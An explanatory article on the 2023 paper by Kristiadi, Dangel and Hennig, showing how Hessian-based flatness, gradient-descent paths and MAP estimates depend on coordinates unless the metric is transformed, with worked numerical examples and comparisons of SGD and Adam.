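# Agustinus Kristiadi on the geometry of neural network parameter spaces under reparametrization

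## What a reparametrization is and how to recognise one

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023), by Agustinus Kristiadi, Felix Dangel and Philipp Hennig, is a machine learning paper about the coordinates used to describe a neural network. A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and θ stands for all of them together. The same network can be described with different numbers, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Some quantities that researchers compute from the weights change with the description, including the flatness of the loss around a trained network, the path that training takes and the most probable weights. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this to a metric, a rule for lengths and angles in parameter space, which researchers implicitly assume in each calculation but do not transform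 when the coordinates change. The paper was a spotlight at the NeurIPS conference. Kristiadi, whose *Resume* lists earlier Bayesian work on overconfident neural networks, is now an assistant professor at Western University in Ontario.

The loss L(θ) measures how badly a network with parameters θ fits the training data. During training, an optimizer changes θ to lower the loss and, if all goes well, ends near a minimum, a point where no small change to θ lowers the loss further. With a single parameter, the second derivative measures how quickly the loss rises around the minimum. With d parameters, the second derivatives form a d × d matrix, the Hessian H. Researchers usually summarize H with one number, such as its trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) or its largest eigenvalue (the curvature in the steepest direction). A small value means a flat minimum and a large value a sharp one.

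Interest in flatness comes from a conjecture that networks at flat minima generalize better, meaning they do better on data they did not see in training. The 2023 paper starts from a criticism of that conjecture.

### Two ways to sharpen a minimum

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) made two separate arguments in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. One concerns ReLU networks, whose hidden units output max(z, 0). If you multiply all the weights going into a hidden layer by a positive number α and divide all the weights coming out of it by α, the network's output stays the same on every input. The factors cancel because max(αz, 0) equals α·max(z, 0).

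The curvature does change, though. A simple example is the network θ₂·max(θ₁x, 0) with one training example, x = 1 with target 1, and the squared error (θ₁θ₂ − 1)² as its loss. The weights (1, 1) fit the example perfectly, and the trace of the Hessian there is 4. With α = 0.1 the weights become (0.1, 10), which give the same function, but the trace is now 200.02. Dinh and colleagues proved that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum that makes the same predictions, and so generalizes equally well, but whose largest Hessian eigenvalue can be made as large as one likes.

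Layer rescaling also breaks other definitions of flatness. If flatness means the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays low, that volume is infinite for every minimum, so the definition cannot distinguish between them. If sharpness means the highest loss within a small ball around the minimum, rescaling can turn any minimum into a sharp one that computes the same function. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar failure under layer rescaling for a variant that searches only a random subspace of the ball.

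Their other argument works for any network, ReLU or not. It keeps the network the same and changes only how its parameters are expressed. They write the old parameters as an invertible function of new ones, θ = g(η). The loss in the new parameters is L(g(η)), and at a minimum its Hessian equals the old Hessian multiplied on both sides by the derivatives of g. The choice of g therefore gives a great deal of control over the curvature. In a one-dimensional illustration, Dinh and colleagues start with a loss whose minima all have roughly the same curvature, and use a suitable g to make one of them much flatter or much sharper than the rest without changing any predictions. They concluded that a correlation between curvature and generalization means nothing unless the parametrization is fixed.

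Kristiadi and colleagues address only the argument from coordinates and carefully distinguish it from the argument from rescaling. Applying their results requires the same distinction, so the first step with any transformed network is to identify the kind of transformation.

### Coordinates, symmetry or another model

A *reparametrization* is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates ψ = φ(θ) whose inverse is also smooth. It gives a second parameter space with its own loss formula, and the two formulas give the same loss at corresponding points. For example, some Bayesian methods represent the uncertainty about each weight by a Gaussian with its own variance, which must stay positive. Software often stores the logarithm of the variance instead, because a logarithm can take any real value. A variance of 4 is stored as about 1.386, and exponentiating recovers the 4, so the Gaussian is unchanged.

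A *symmetry* is a move from one parameter setting to another, in the same coordinates and with the same loss formula, that leaves the network's function unchanged. The ReLU rescaling from (1, 1) to (0.1, 10) is one. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue many more in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights is a symmetry of most feedforward networks. Networks with tanh units allow sign flips, and in the attention layers of a transformer one can multiply the query weights by an invertible matrix and undo the effect in the key weights.

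A change of coordinates can accidentally introduce a new symmetry. WeightNorm, a common training technique, splits a weight vector into a length and a direction. Kristiadi and colleagues list it as a reparametrization akin to polar coordinates, valid as long as the weight vector is not zero. But the usual implementation, which Dinh and colleagues describe, stores the direction as an ordinary vector v and divides by its length when it needs the direction. This takes one more number than the original weight vector, and doubling v leaves the weights unchanged. Because of this symmetry, the map back to the original weights is no longer one-to-one.

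If the function or the prior changes, the result is a different model. The prior is the probability distribution over weights before any data are seen, and in ordinary training the random initialization serves as the prior. For example, if someone inserts a factor of ½ into a layer's formula but leaves the initialization unchanged, the untrained network tends to give smaller outputs, and relabelling the weights can't account for that. Comparing curvature before and after this edit therefore means comparing two different models.

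### The dispute over wide networks

Kristiadi and colleagues treat two conventions as different models, whereas most of the literature treats them as two parametrizations of one network. Their conclusion looks too strong, and assessing it depends on the bookkeeping that the check requires.

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) showed that as a network's hidden layers grow infinitely wide, a fixed function of pairs of inputs, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), governs training. For two inputs, the NTK multiplies the derivative of the network's output with respect to each parameter at one input by the same derivative at the other, then sums these products over all parameters. It measures how far a training step on one input moves the output at the other.

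In the *standard* parametrization, a layer with h inputs multiplies them by weights w, drawn at random with initial variance 1/h (setting an overall scale constant to 1). In the *NTK* parametrization, the weights u start with variance 1, and the layer's formula multiplies them by an explicit factor of 1/√h. *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization* (Sohl-Dickstein, Novak and colleagues, 2020) shows that, as width grows, the kernel diverges under the standard parametrization but converges to a finite limit under the NTK one.

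Kristiadi and colleagues conclude from this difference that the two conventions are two architectures with two priors. If they were only two coordinate systems for one network, they argue, the kernel would agree once everything was transformed properly. They test this with the map ψ = θ/√h. Under a true reparametrization, the network in the new coordinates first undoes the scaling and then uses the weights, so it computes the original function. The NTK network instead uses the scaled weights as they are. The same Gaussian prior, with variance 1/h, also describes both θ and ψ, although rescaling the weights should change the variance.

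The argument is sound for the map they test, but that map goes in the wrong direction, and the one needed is u = √h·w. With h = 4, a standard weight of 0.3 becomes an NTK weight of 0.6, which the layer's factor of ½ turns back into 0.3, so the output is the same. The prior also carries over, because doubling a random number of variance ¼ gives one of variance 1, which is the NTK initialization. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, write out this diagonal rescaling for a whole network and show that it carries over both the function and the initialization. Jacot and colleagues had already noted that the two conventions represent the same set of functions and differ in the scale of the derivatives.

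The metric does not carry over. Plain gradient descent on u is equivalent to gradient descent on w with a separate learning rate for each layer's weights, inversely proportional to the width of the previous layer. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove this for continuous-time training, and *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) describes the NTK convention in the same way. Experiments by Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues also give some support. They trained finite networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, under both conventions, searching for a good learning rate in each case and dividing the standard convention's rate by the largest layer width. The two kinds of network performed similarly.

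So the two conventions are better described as one model in two coordinate systems, trained with two different metrics. Kristiadi and colleagues include the learning rate among the things that differ, and that part of their claim is correct. It also fits their general thesis fairly well, because one kernel diverges and the other converges as a result of not transforming the identity metric between coordinate systems.

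The word "parametrization" itself causes some of the confusion. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), it means a choice of three things for a network of width n, namely a multiplier n^(−a) in front of each trainable weight, an initial variance n^(−2b) and a learning rate proportional to n^(−c). Raising a and lowering b by the same amount is a change of coordinates. Changing b alone changes the prior, and changing c alone changes how the network trains. When a paper reports that a result "depends on the parametrization", it helps to check which of these changes it means.

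### How each object transforms

Once a transformation has passed the check as a reparametrization, each object in the calculation has its own rule for getting from θ to ψ. The rules use the Jacobian J, the matrix of first derivatives of ψ with respect to θ. Kristiadi and colleagues take them from Riemannian geometry, which studies lengths and curvature in arbitrary coordinates. The one-parameter map ψ = 3θ, whose Jacobian is 3, is enough to illustrate the rules.

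| Object | Rule | Under ψ = 3θ |
|---|---|---|
| Function, such as the loss L | L̂(ψ) = L(φ⁻¹(ψ)) | θ² becomes ψ²/9 |
| Vector v, such as a small step in the parameters | v̂ = Jv | 1 becomes 3 |
| Covector ω, such as the list of partial derivatives of the loss | ω̂ = (J⁻¹)ᵀω | 1 becomes 1/3 |
| Metric G | Ĝ = (J⁻¹)ᵀGJ⁻¹ | 1 becomes 1/9 |

People mix up vectors and covectors because both look like lists of numbers. A vector is a displacement, and a covector takes a displacement and returns a number. For example, the partial derivatives of the loss form a covector, which takes a small step and returns the first-order change in the loss. If a step of 1 in θ is a step of 3 in ψ, the slope per unit of ψ is a third of the slope per unit of θ. The factors 3 and 1/3 cancel, so the first-order change in the loss is the same in both parametrizations.

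The metric G is a positive-definite matrix, so every nonzero step has a positive length. The squared length of a step v is vᵀGv. In the θ coordinates, with the default metric of 1, a step of 1 has squared length 1. In the ψ coordinates, the same step is 3 and the metric is 1/9, so its squared length is 3 × 1/9 × 3, which is again 1. The mistake is to leave the metric at 1 in the ψ coordinates, which gives a squared length of 9.

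If a map is not a plain rescaling, the correction varies from point to point, so no single constant can make it. For example, when a variance is replaced by its logarithm, the Jacobian J is one over the variance. An identity metric on the variance then becomes the square of the variance, which is 16 where the variance is 4 and ¼ where it is ½.

Automatic differentiation, the routine standard software uses to compute derivatives by the chain rule, correctly applies the rules for functions and covectors. For ψ²/9 at ψ = 3, it returns a derivative of 2/3, which is a third of the derivative of θ² at θ = 1, as it should be. The second derivative also correctly drops from 2 to 2/9. But an identity metric usually doesn't appear in the code, so the software doesn't transform it, and the minimum appears nine times flatter to a user who measures flatness by the second derivative. Dividing by the transformed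 metric, as the Hessian operator G⁻¹H does, restores the value of 2.

Kristiadi and colleagues call their work a "guardrail" for existing and future methods, and say they are not proposing better measures of generalization or better optimizers. Any positive-definite metric will give consistent answers if it transforms properly, so consistency is not a reason to choose one such metric over another.

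They also leave symmetry to future work. This limit matters because the same formula can act as a symmetry or as a reparametrization. In the earlier example of the tiny ReLU network at (1, 1), if (0.1, 10) is only a new label for the same point, the metric's diagonal entries change from 1 and 1 to 100 and 0.01, and the trace of the Hessian operator stays at 4. If the weights actually move to (0.1, 10) in the original coordinates, the metric remains the identity and the trace becomes 200.02. Both cases satisfy every rule in the table, so Dinh and colleagues' argument from rescaling still holds.

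## Measuring flatness so that the result does not depend on coordinates

Kristiadi and colleagues measure flatness with the Hessian operator E = G⁻¹H instead of the Hessian H alone. The calculation has five steps.

1. Check that the network is at a minimum of the loss whose Hessian you are about to take.
2. Write down the metric G in the coordinates where you assume it, even if it is the identity matrix.
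3. If you work in other coordinates, transform G along with H.
4. Multiply H by the inverse of G to get E.
5. Report the trace, determinant or eigenvalues of E, along with the metric you assumed.

### Why these numbers stay the same

At a minimum the Hessian follows the same transformation rule as the metric. Under a reparametrization ψ = φ(θ) with Jacobian J, the two matrices become

Ĝ = (J⁻¹)ᵀGJ⁻¹ and Ĥ = (J⁻¹)ᵀHJ⁻¹.

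Inverting a product reverses the order of its factors, so Ĝ⁻¹ = JG⁻¹Jᵀ. The new operator is therefore

Ê = Ĝ⁻¹Ĥ = JG⁻¹Jᵀ(J⁻¹)ᵀHJ⁻¹ = JG⁻¹HJ⁻¹ = JEJ⁻¹.

In the new coordinates, E becomes Ê = JEJ⁻¹, which has the same determinant, trace and eigenvalues as E. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, and det J and det J⁻¹ multiply to 1. The trace of a product stays the same if you move the last factor to the front, which puts J⁻¹ next to J, so they cancel. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the same step to prove the result for one particular metric. If Ev = λv, then the vector v becomes Jv in the new coordinates, and Ê(Jv) = JEv = λ(Jv), so λ is also an eigenvalue of Ê.

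The individual entries of E do change with the coordinates, so its largest diagonal entry, for example, is not a reliable measure of flatness. The Hessian alone has a factor of J⁻¹ on both sides, and these factors don't cancel, so its determinant becomes det H/(det J)².

Kristiadi and colleagues drop the inverse on G partway through their proofs, which end with GH where they should have G⁻¹H. Their conclusion holds once the inverse is restored, but code that uses GH will give results that depend on the coordinates. For L = θ² and ψ = 3θ, GH is 2 in θ and 2/81 in ψ. *Flatness After All?* (2025), which uses their operator with another metric, includes the inverse.

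Their worked example extends the loss θ² to d parameters, L = Σθᵢ², again under ψ = 3θ. The Hessian changes from 2I, where I is the identity matrix, to (2/9)I, so its determinant falls from 2ᵈ to (2/9)ᵈ. With ten parameters, the determinant falls from 1024 to about 0.0000003, but the trace falls only from 20 to about 2.2 because it adds the eigenvalues instead of multiplying them. Multiplying the new Hessian by 9I, the inverse of the transformed metric, gives Ê = 2I, which has the original determinant and trace.

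### The "type mismatch"

In the blog post *The Invariance of the Hessian and Its Eigenvalues, Determinant, and Trace*, Kristiadi traces the problem to a "type mismatch". The Hessian is a bilinear map, which takes two vectors and returns a number. When both vectors are the same small step v away from a minimum, half of that number, ½vᵀHv, approximates the rise in loss and is the same in all coordinates. Eigenvalues, however, are defined for linear maps, which take a vector and return a vector. An eigenvector is a vector that the map only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.

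Software can compute eigenvalues for either kind of map, since both are d × d arrays. But Hv is a covector, like the list of partial derivatives, so Hv = λv sets a covector equal to a multiple of a vector. Under ψ = 3θ, the left side shrinks to a third and v triples, so λ has to fall by a factor of nine to keep the equation true. Multiplying Hv by G⁻¹ turns it into a vector, so both sides of G⁻¹Hv = λv triple and λ stays the same.

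The post also interprets E as the shape operator of the loss surface. Geometers use this operator to define a surface's curvatures, and its determinant is the Gaussian curvature. E matches the shape operator exactly at a minimum, but where the surface slopes, its curvature also depends on the slope.

Without a metric, a change of coordinates generally preserves only the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues of the Hessian. For example, a suitable linear map turns any positive-definite Hessian into the identity matrix. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) tries to do without a metric by using each eigenvalue's share of the trace. It argues that a linear reparametrization can set the trace to any value without changing these shares. This is true of the special reparametrizations it considers, but not of linear ones in general. If H = 2I with two parameters, each eigenvalue has half of the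 trace. Stretching only the second parameter by a factor of three makes the eigenvalues 2 and 2/9, with shares of 90% and 10%.

### What the correction amounts to

If G is the identity in the θ coordinates, E equals H there, and Ê has the same trace, determinant and eigenvalues as H. You could therefore get the same values without the correction by mapping the network back to θ and computing the ordinary Hessian.

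The result then depends on which coordinates count as the original ones. Suppose one researcher assumes the identity metric in θ and another assumes it in ψ = 3θ. For L = θ², the first gets 2 and the second gets 2/9. They will still disagree even if each correctly converts their answer to the other's coordinates, because they have assumed different metrics.

Some researchers change the metric without describing it that way. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) uses an "adaptive Hessian", which multiplies the i-th row and the i-th column of H by the size of the i-th weight wᵢ. If no weight is zero, this matrix has the same eigenvalues as E for a metric with 1/wᵢ² on the diagonal, which measures a change in each weight relative to that weight's size. Recomputing this metric from the new values gives the correct metric if you rescale individual weights,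 but not if you replace the weights by their logarithms. In that case, you have to transform the original metric instead.

### Away from a minimum

The Hessian transforms by the same rule as the metric only where the slope of the loss is zero. Elsewhere, the chain and product rules add a term to the second derivative, which can make a loss with no curvature appear curved. For example, the loss L = θ is a straight line, so its second derivative is 0. With ψ = log θ, for positive θ, the loss becomes e^ψ, whose second derivative is also e^ψ. At θ = 2 this equals 2. Dividing by the transformed metric, θ² = 4, gives 0.5 instead of 0.

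Riemannian geometry removes the false curvature with a *connection term*. The full definition of the Hessian is

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ − Σₖ Γᵏᵢⱼ ∂L/∂θₖ,

where the coefficients Γ depend on how the metric varies from point to point. With an identity metric they are all zero, so ordinary calculus can leave them out. But they do not stay zero under a nonlinear map. In the example, the coefficient in the ψ coordinates is the second derivative of θ with respect to ψ, times the derivative of ψ with respect to θ, or e^ψ × e^(−ψ) = 1. The slope of the loss is e^ψ, so the corrected Hessian is e^ψ − 1 × e^ψ = 0, as it should be for a straight line.

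With this term included, E is invariant everywhere. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that automatic differentiation does not supply the term, so the user has to add it.

The extra term in the Hessian matters in practice because training rarely ends exactly at a minimum. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, aims at a minimum of the loss plus the penalty, where the slope of the loss alone is usually not zero. The Hessian should then include the penalty too. Linear maps such as ψ = 3θ add no extra term because their second derivatives are zero. For a nonlinear map, the easiest precaution is to return to the coordinates in which the metric is the identity.

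### When the determinant is zero

For large networks, the determinant is often useless as a measure of flatness. Many networks are overparametrized, with far more parameters than they need to fit the data, and Zhao and colleagues note that such models have large sets of parameter settings with identical outputs. The loss is constant along such a set. If the set passes smoothly through a minimum, the Hessian H has a zero eigenvalue there, so det H is zero, and so is the determinant of E, which equals det H/det G.

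The two-weight ReLU network from the previous section shows the problem. The Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0 at the weights (1, 1), and 200.02 and 0 at (0.1, 10). The determinant is zero at both points, but the trace and the largest eigenvalue differ.

One way around this is to multiply only the nonzero eigenvalues of E, which do not depend on the coordinates either. Computed eigenvalues are seldom exactly zero, so this requires a cutoff, which should apply to the eigenvalues of E, not those of H. Another common fix is to add a small multiple of the identity to H before taking the determinant, but this makes the result depend on the coordinates again. Adding the same multiple of G instead, and transforming G as usual, avoids this problem.

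Redundant parameters can also make the metric singular. Kristiadi and colleagues note that this happens in overparametrized networks with the Fisher metric, which measures how much a small change in the parameters alters the model's predicted probabilities. G⁻¹ then does not exist, so E is undefined.

### Computing E for a real network

The Hessian H of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so in practice one works with Hessian-vector products, which software can compute without storing H. In *Position* (2025), Dangel, Eschenhagen and colleagues, including Kristiadi, cite measurements in which such a product took two to four times as long to compute as a gradient and used two to three times the memory. Their PyTorch library, curvlinops, provides these products and routines for estimating a matrix's trace and eigenvalue distribution.

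The same approach works for E. To estimate the trace, you draw a vector v whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, compute Hv, multiply the result by G⁻¹ and take the dot product with v. The average over many draws approaches the trace of E. If the metric is the identity in θ but you are working in ψ, you don't have to invert a matrix, because Ĝ⁻¹ is JJᵀ.

E is usually not symmetric, although G and H are, and many eigenvalue routines accept only symmetric matrices. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, point out that G^(−1/2)HG^(−1/2) is symmetric and has the same eigenvalues as E. The trace also depends on whether the loss is a sum or an average over the training examples. With 50,000 images, the two traces differ by a factor of 50,000. No metric corrects for this, since the sum and the average are different functions.

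### One network, three values of sharpness

Kristiadi and colleagues demonstrate the problem on CIFAR-10. They trained a convolutional network, WideResNet-16-4, for 100 passes through the data with each of two optimizers, SGD and Adam. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) follows the gradient computed on small batches of data. Adam also adapts each parameter's step size to the size of its recent gradients. The researchers then expressed the SGD network in coordinates half or twice as large and remeasured the trace of the ordinary Hessian. The generalization gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy.

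| Optimizer | Coordinates | Generalization gap | Trace of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | θ | 7.2% | 1929.8 |
| SGD | θ | 5.2% | 1531.8 |
| SGD | ψ = ½θ | 5.2% | 6143.7 |
| SGD | ψ = 2θ | 5.2% | 383.6 |

In the original coordinates, SGD has a flatter minimum and a smaller generalization gap than Adam, as the flat-minima conjecture predicts. Rescaling the coordinates changes neither the network nor its gap, but halving them makes the SGD minimum look about three times as sharp as Adam's, and doubling them makes it look about a fifth as sharp.

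Under the transformation rule, halving the coordinates should multiply the trace by four, to 6127.2, and doubling them should divide it by four, to about 383.0. The reported values are within 0.3% of these, well inside the stated margins of error. Transforming the metric cancels the change. The metric becomes 4I in the halved coordinates and ¼I in the doubled ones, so the trace of E is about 1536 and 1534, respectively.

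Applying the same change of coordinates to both networks, instead of only to the SGD network, does not guarantee that their order stays the same. Doubling the coordinates of both divides both traces by four, so SGD still comes out flatter, but a map that stretches the space unevenly can reverse the order. Suppose a loss with one positive parameter has a minimum at θ = 1 with second derivative 4 and another at θ = 10 with second derivative 1. Under ψ = log θ, the second derivative at a minimum is multiplied by θ², so the values become 4 and 100, and the minimum at θ = 10 is now the sharper one. The transformed metric is 1 at the first minimum and 100 at the second, and dividing by it restores the original values of 4 and 1.

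### Comparing SGD with Adam

Kristiadi and colleagues also compared Adam and SGD on four image datasets using the trace of E. They concluded that Adam tends to find much sharper minima than SGD, and that this holds "definitively", meaning in any parametrization. Averaged over five runs, Adam's test accuracy was also lower than SGD's, slightly on the two easier datasets and clearly on the two CIFAR datasets.

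| Dataset | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| FMNIST (items of clothing) | 92.9% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.8% | 71.9% |

The sharpness result doesn't depend on the coordinates, but it depends on the metric, and each optimizer's minimum was measured with that optimizer's own metric. SGD's metric is the identity. Adam's is a matrix built from the gradients. Where the gradients are small, this matrix is small and its inverse is large, which raises the measured sharpness. For example, the same minimum with H = 2 has a sharpness of 2 under the identity metric and 200 under a metric of 0.01. The CIFAR-10 traces in the earlier table use the identity metric for both optimizers, and they show Adam's minimum to be only 26% sharper than SGD's. Any larger difference on that dataset comes from the change of metric.

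Experiments by Cohen and colleagues suggest how large this effect can be. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable when the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H exceeds 2/η, because each step then overshoots the bottom of the valley by more than the last. For Adam, they measured the largest eigenvalue of P⁻¹H, where P is Adam's preconditioning matrix. When they trained on the full dataset at every step, with Adam's usual momentum setting, this eigenvalue typically rose to about 38/η and stayed there. It therefore largely reflects the learning rate that the user chose.

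At Adam's default learning rate of 0.001, the threshold is 38,000. For SGD with the learning rate and momentum that Kristiadi and colleagues used, the corresponding threshold is about 14. They trained on small batches, lowered the learning rate over time and measured the trace, so these thresholds do not predict their results. Still, sharpness values in Adam's and SGD's metrics are on very different scales, and comparing them directly reveals little about which minimum is flatter. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives an exact stability analysis of Adam on quadratic losses.

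Under a reparametrization, Adam's matrix P also has to be taken from the original run and transformed as a metric, because rerunning Adam in the new coordinates gives the wrong matrix. Kristiadi and colleagues identify P with the empirical Fisher metric, which averages products of gradients, but Adam uses the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Under ψ = 3θ, the gradients fall to a third, and so does this square root, whereas a metric has to fall to a ninth.

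Cohen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using one metric for both optimizers, the largest eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, among runs that took equally long to train, Adam ended at sharper minima than gradient descent with momentum. They explain that when Adam becomes unstable, it overshoots and produces large gradients, which increase P and so lower the eigenvalues of P⁻¹H. Adam can then continue into sharper regions that gradient descent would leave. But they reject the general claim that Adam finds sharper minima, because momentum with a small learning rate found sharper ones than Adam with a large learning rate.

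## Keeping training paths, probability densities and Laplace approximations consistent

Leaving the metric untransformed also changes the path that training takes. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the partial derivatives from the parameters. But a change in the parameters is a vector and the partial derivatives form a covector, so the subtraction needs a metric to convert one into the other. In the limit of very small steps, the full rule is

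dθ/dt = −G⁻¹∇L,

where ∇L is the list of partial derivatives and t is training time. With an identity metric, G⁻¹ drops out of the formula.

For L = θ², gradient flow gives dθ/dt = −2θ, so θ shrinks as e^(−2t). In the coordinates ψ = 3θ, transforming only the gradient gives dψ/dt = −2ψ/9, so both ψ and θ shrink as e^(−2t/9), which is nine times slower. The metric is 1 in θ and becomes 1/9 in ψ. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the transformed metric gives dψ/dt = −2ψ, which restores the original rate.

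Reparametrizing a model without transforming the metric changes only the speed of training if there is one parameter, but with several, training can end at a different model. Suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and has to fit one example, with both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit it perfectly. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5). If ψ₁ = 3θ₁ replaces the first weight and the metric stays untransformed, θ₁ moves at a ninth of the speed of θ₂, and training ends at (θ₁, θ₂) = (0.1, 0.9). On the new input (1, 0), the first model predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 0.1.

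### Metrics that standard software transforms correctly

Natural gradient descent uses the Fisher metric as G, and its supporters often recommend it because its path does not depend on the coordinates. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that every metric has this property if the user transforms it when changing coordinates. The Fisher metric is special only in that automatic differentiation already performs this transformation.

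The Fisher matrix is the average of ggᵀ over the outputs that the model predicts, where g is the vector of partial derivatives of an output's log-probability with respect to the parameters. Under a reparametrization, the chain rule turns g into (J⁻¹)ᵀg, so ggᵀ becomes (J⁻¹)ᵀggᵀJ⁻¹, which is how a metric transforms. Recomputing the Fisher matrix in the new coordinates therefore gives the correctly transformed matrix.

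In *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, Martens (2014) proves the same for a larger family of matrices. The family includes the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, a common substitute for the Hessian that leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs. Like the Fisher matrix, the Gauss-Newton matrix is built from first derivatives of the network, with a fixed kind of matrix between them. The Hessian is not in the family, because away from a minimum it gains the extra term described in the previous section.

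The full Fisher matrix is rarely practical for large networks, and the usual approximations to it don't automatically transform correctly under reparametrization. Keeping only the diagonal works if each new parameter depends on a single old one, but not if the map mixes parameters. For example, rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns a diagonal Fisher matrix with entries 1 and 4 into one with diagonal entries of 2.5 and off-diagonal entries of size 1.5. The diagonal approximation discards the off-diagonal entries, so it no longer describes the same metric.

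Another shortcut is damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity to the Fisher matrix so that it has an inverse. *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (2018) notes that the method is then no longer independent of the parametrization. Suppose the Fisher matrix is the single number 1 and the damping is 0.1. Under ψ = 3θ, the Fisher part falls to 1/9 but the damping stays at 0.1. Converted back to θ, the total is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the damping is now nine times as strong. Choosing the damped matrix in one coordinate system and transforming the whole sum avoids this.

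### Finite steps

Even with the right metric, the training path can still depend on the coordinates, because each step has a finite size and follows a straight line in the coordinates in use. If the map is nonlinear, a straight line in ψ is a curve in θ. For L = θ² at θ = 1, a step with learning rate 0.1 gives θ = 0.8. The same step in log θ, with the metric transformed, gives θ = e^(−0.2), or about 0.819. With a learning rate of 0.01, the two results are 0.98 and about 0.9802. Making the step ten times smaller reduces the disagreement per step almost a hundredfold, although training then needs ten times as many steps. Martens proves that the agreement is exact for linear maps, with or without a constant shift, and approximate for other smooth maps.

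Song, Song and Ermon (2018) tested this in *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* by fitting a gamma distribution, a standard distribution for positive numbers, in four parametrizations. Ordinary natural gradient descent produced a different loss curve in each. When they solved the continuous equation exactly, the four curves coincided, and when they used updates that follow the curved path more closely, the curves nearly coincided. Kristiadi and colleagues treat the remaining error as a matter of solving the equation more accurately, separate from how the metric is chosen and transformed.

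### Why the most probable value moves

Bayesian methods combine the prior with the data to get a *posterior*, a probability distribution over the weights. The weights with the highest posterior density are the *MAP estimate* (maximum a posteriori). Ordinary training with weight decay finds such an estimate for a Gaussian prior. But where the density is highest depends on the coordinates, even if the optimizer doesn't depend on them.

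The density f(θ) = θe^(−θ), for positive θ, shows why. Its integral is 1 and its peak, or mode, is at θ = 1. A density is an amount of probability per unit of the coordinate, so it has to change when the units do. In ψ = log θ, a short interval around θ is shorter by a factor of θ, and the same probability over a shorter interval means a higher density. The usual change-of-variables rule therefore multiplies the density by θ:

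q(ψ) = f(e^ψ)·e^ψ = e^(2ψ)·exp(−e^ψ).

This function peaks at ψ = log 2, or θ = 2. At θ = 1 the density is 0.368 in both coordinates, but at θ = 2 it is 0.271 in θ and 0.541 in log θ.

Kristiadi and colleagues keep the mode in place by dividing the density by √det G, which gives probability per unit of volume under the metric. With an identity metric in the θ coordinates, this leaves the density unchanged. In log θ, the transformed metric is θ², so dividing by θ recovers θe^(−θ), with its mode at θ = 1. The same cancellation works in any number of dimensions, because a reparametrization multiplies both the density and √det G by |det J⁻¹|.

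The mode still depends on the metric assumed at the start. An identity metric in log θ becomes 1/θ² in θ. Dividing f by the square root of this metric, 1/θ, gives θ²e^(−θ), which peaks at θ = 2 in both coordinate systems. The modes at 1 and 2 are both consistent, and the geometry provides no reason to prefer either.

Many Bayesian quantities avoid this choice because they are computed by integrating the density rather than finding its peak. The probability that θ is below 1 is 26.4% and the average value of θ is 2, whether one integrates over θ or log θ. Likewise, averaging a network's prediction over the exact posterior requires no metric.

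### The Jeffreys prior

The *Jeffreys prior*, a classic attempt to choose a prior that does not depend on the coordinates, has a density proportional to √det F, where F is the Fisher matrix. Dividing this density by √det F leaves a constant, so the prior is uniform with respect to the volume defined by the Fisher metric.

For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the Fisher matrix for one toss is 1/(p(1 − p)). The Jeffreys prior is the square root of this, divided by π to make the total probability 1. Its density in p rises steeply near 0 and 1, but its density in the coordinate arcsin √p is constant because the Fisher metric is constant there. One third of the prior probability lies between p = 0 and p = 0.25, because that interval covers one third of the total Fisher length.

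If one also uses the Fisher metric to locate the posterior's mode, the prior cancels and the mode is the value of p that makes the data most probable. But the construction fails for many large networks because redundant parameters make F singular, so its determinant is zero and there is no density to normalize.

### Fitting a Gaussian at the mode

The *Laplace approximation* replaces a complicated density with a Gaussian centered at the mode, whose inverse covariance is the Hessian of the negative log-density at that point. It also estimates the density's integral. With one parameter, the estimate is the density's height at the mode times √(2π/H), where H is the Hessian. For θe^(−θ), the height is e^(−1) and H is 1, so the estimate is 0.922, while the true integral is 1.

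In log θ, the height is 4e^(−2) and H is 2, which gives 0.960. This is a gamma density, and *Likelihood approximations via Gaussian approximate inference* (2024) derives the general result for gamma densities.

| Coordinates | Mode, as a value of θ | Estimate of the integral |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 1 | 0.922 |
| log θ | 2 | 0.960 |
| √θ | 1.5 | 1.028 |
| log θ, with the identity metric transformed from θ | 1 | 0.922 |

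Transforming the metric makes the estimates in θ and log θ agree, but they agree on the less accurate of the two values. The exact integral is the same in every coordinate system, so the estimates in the table differ only because a Gaussian fits better in some coordinates than in others.

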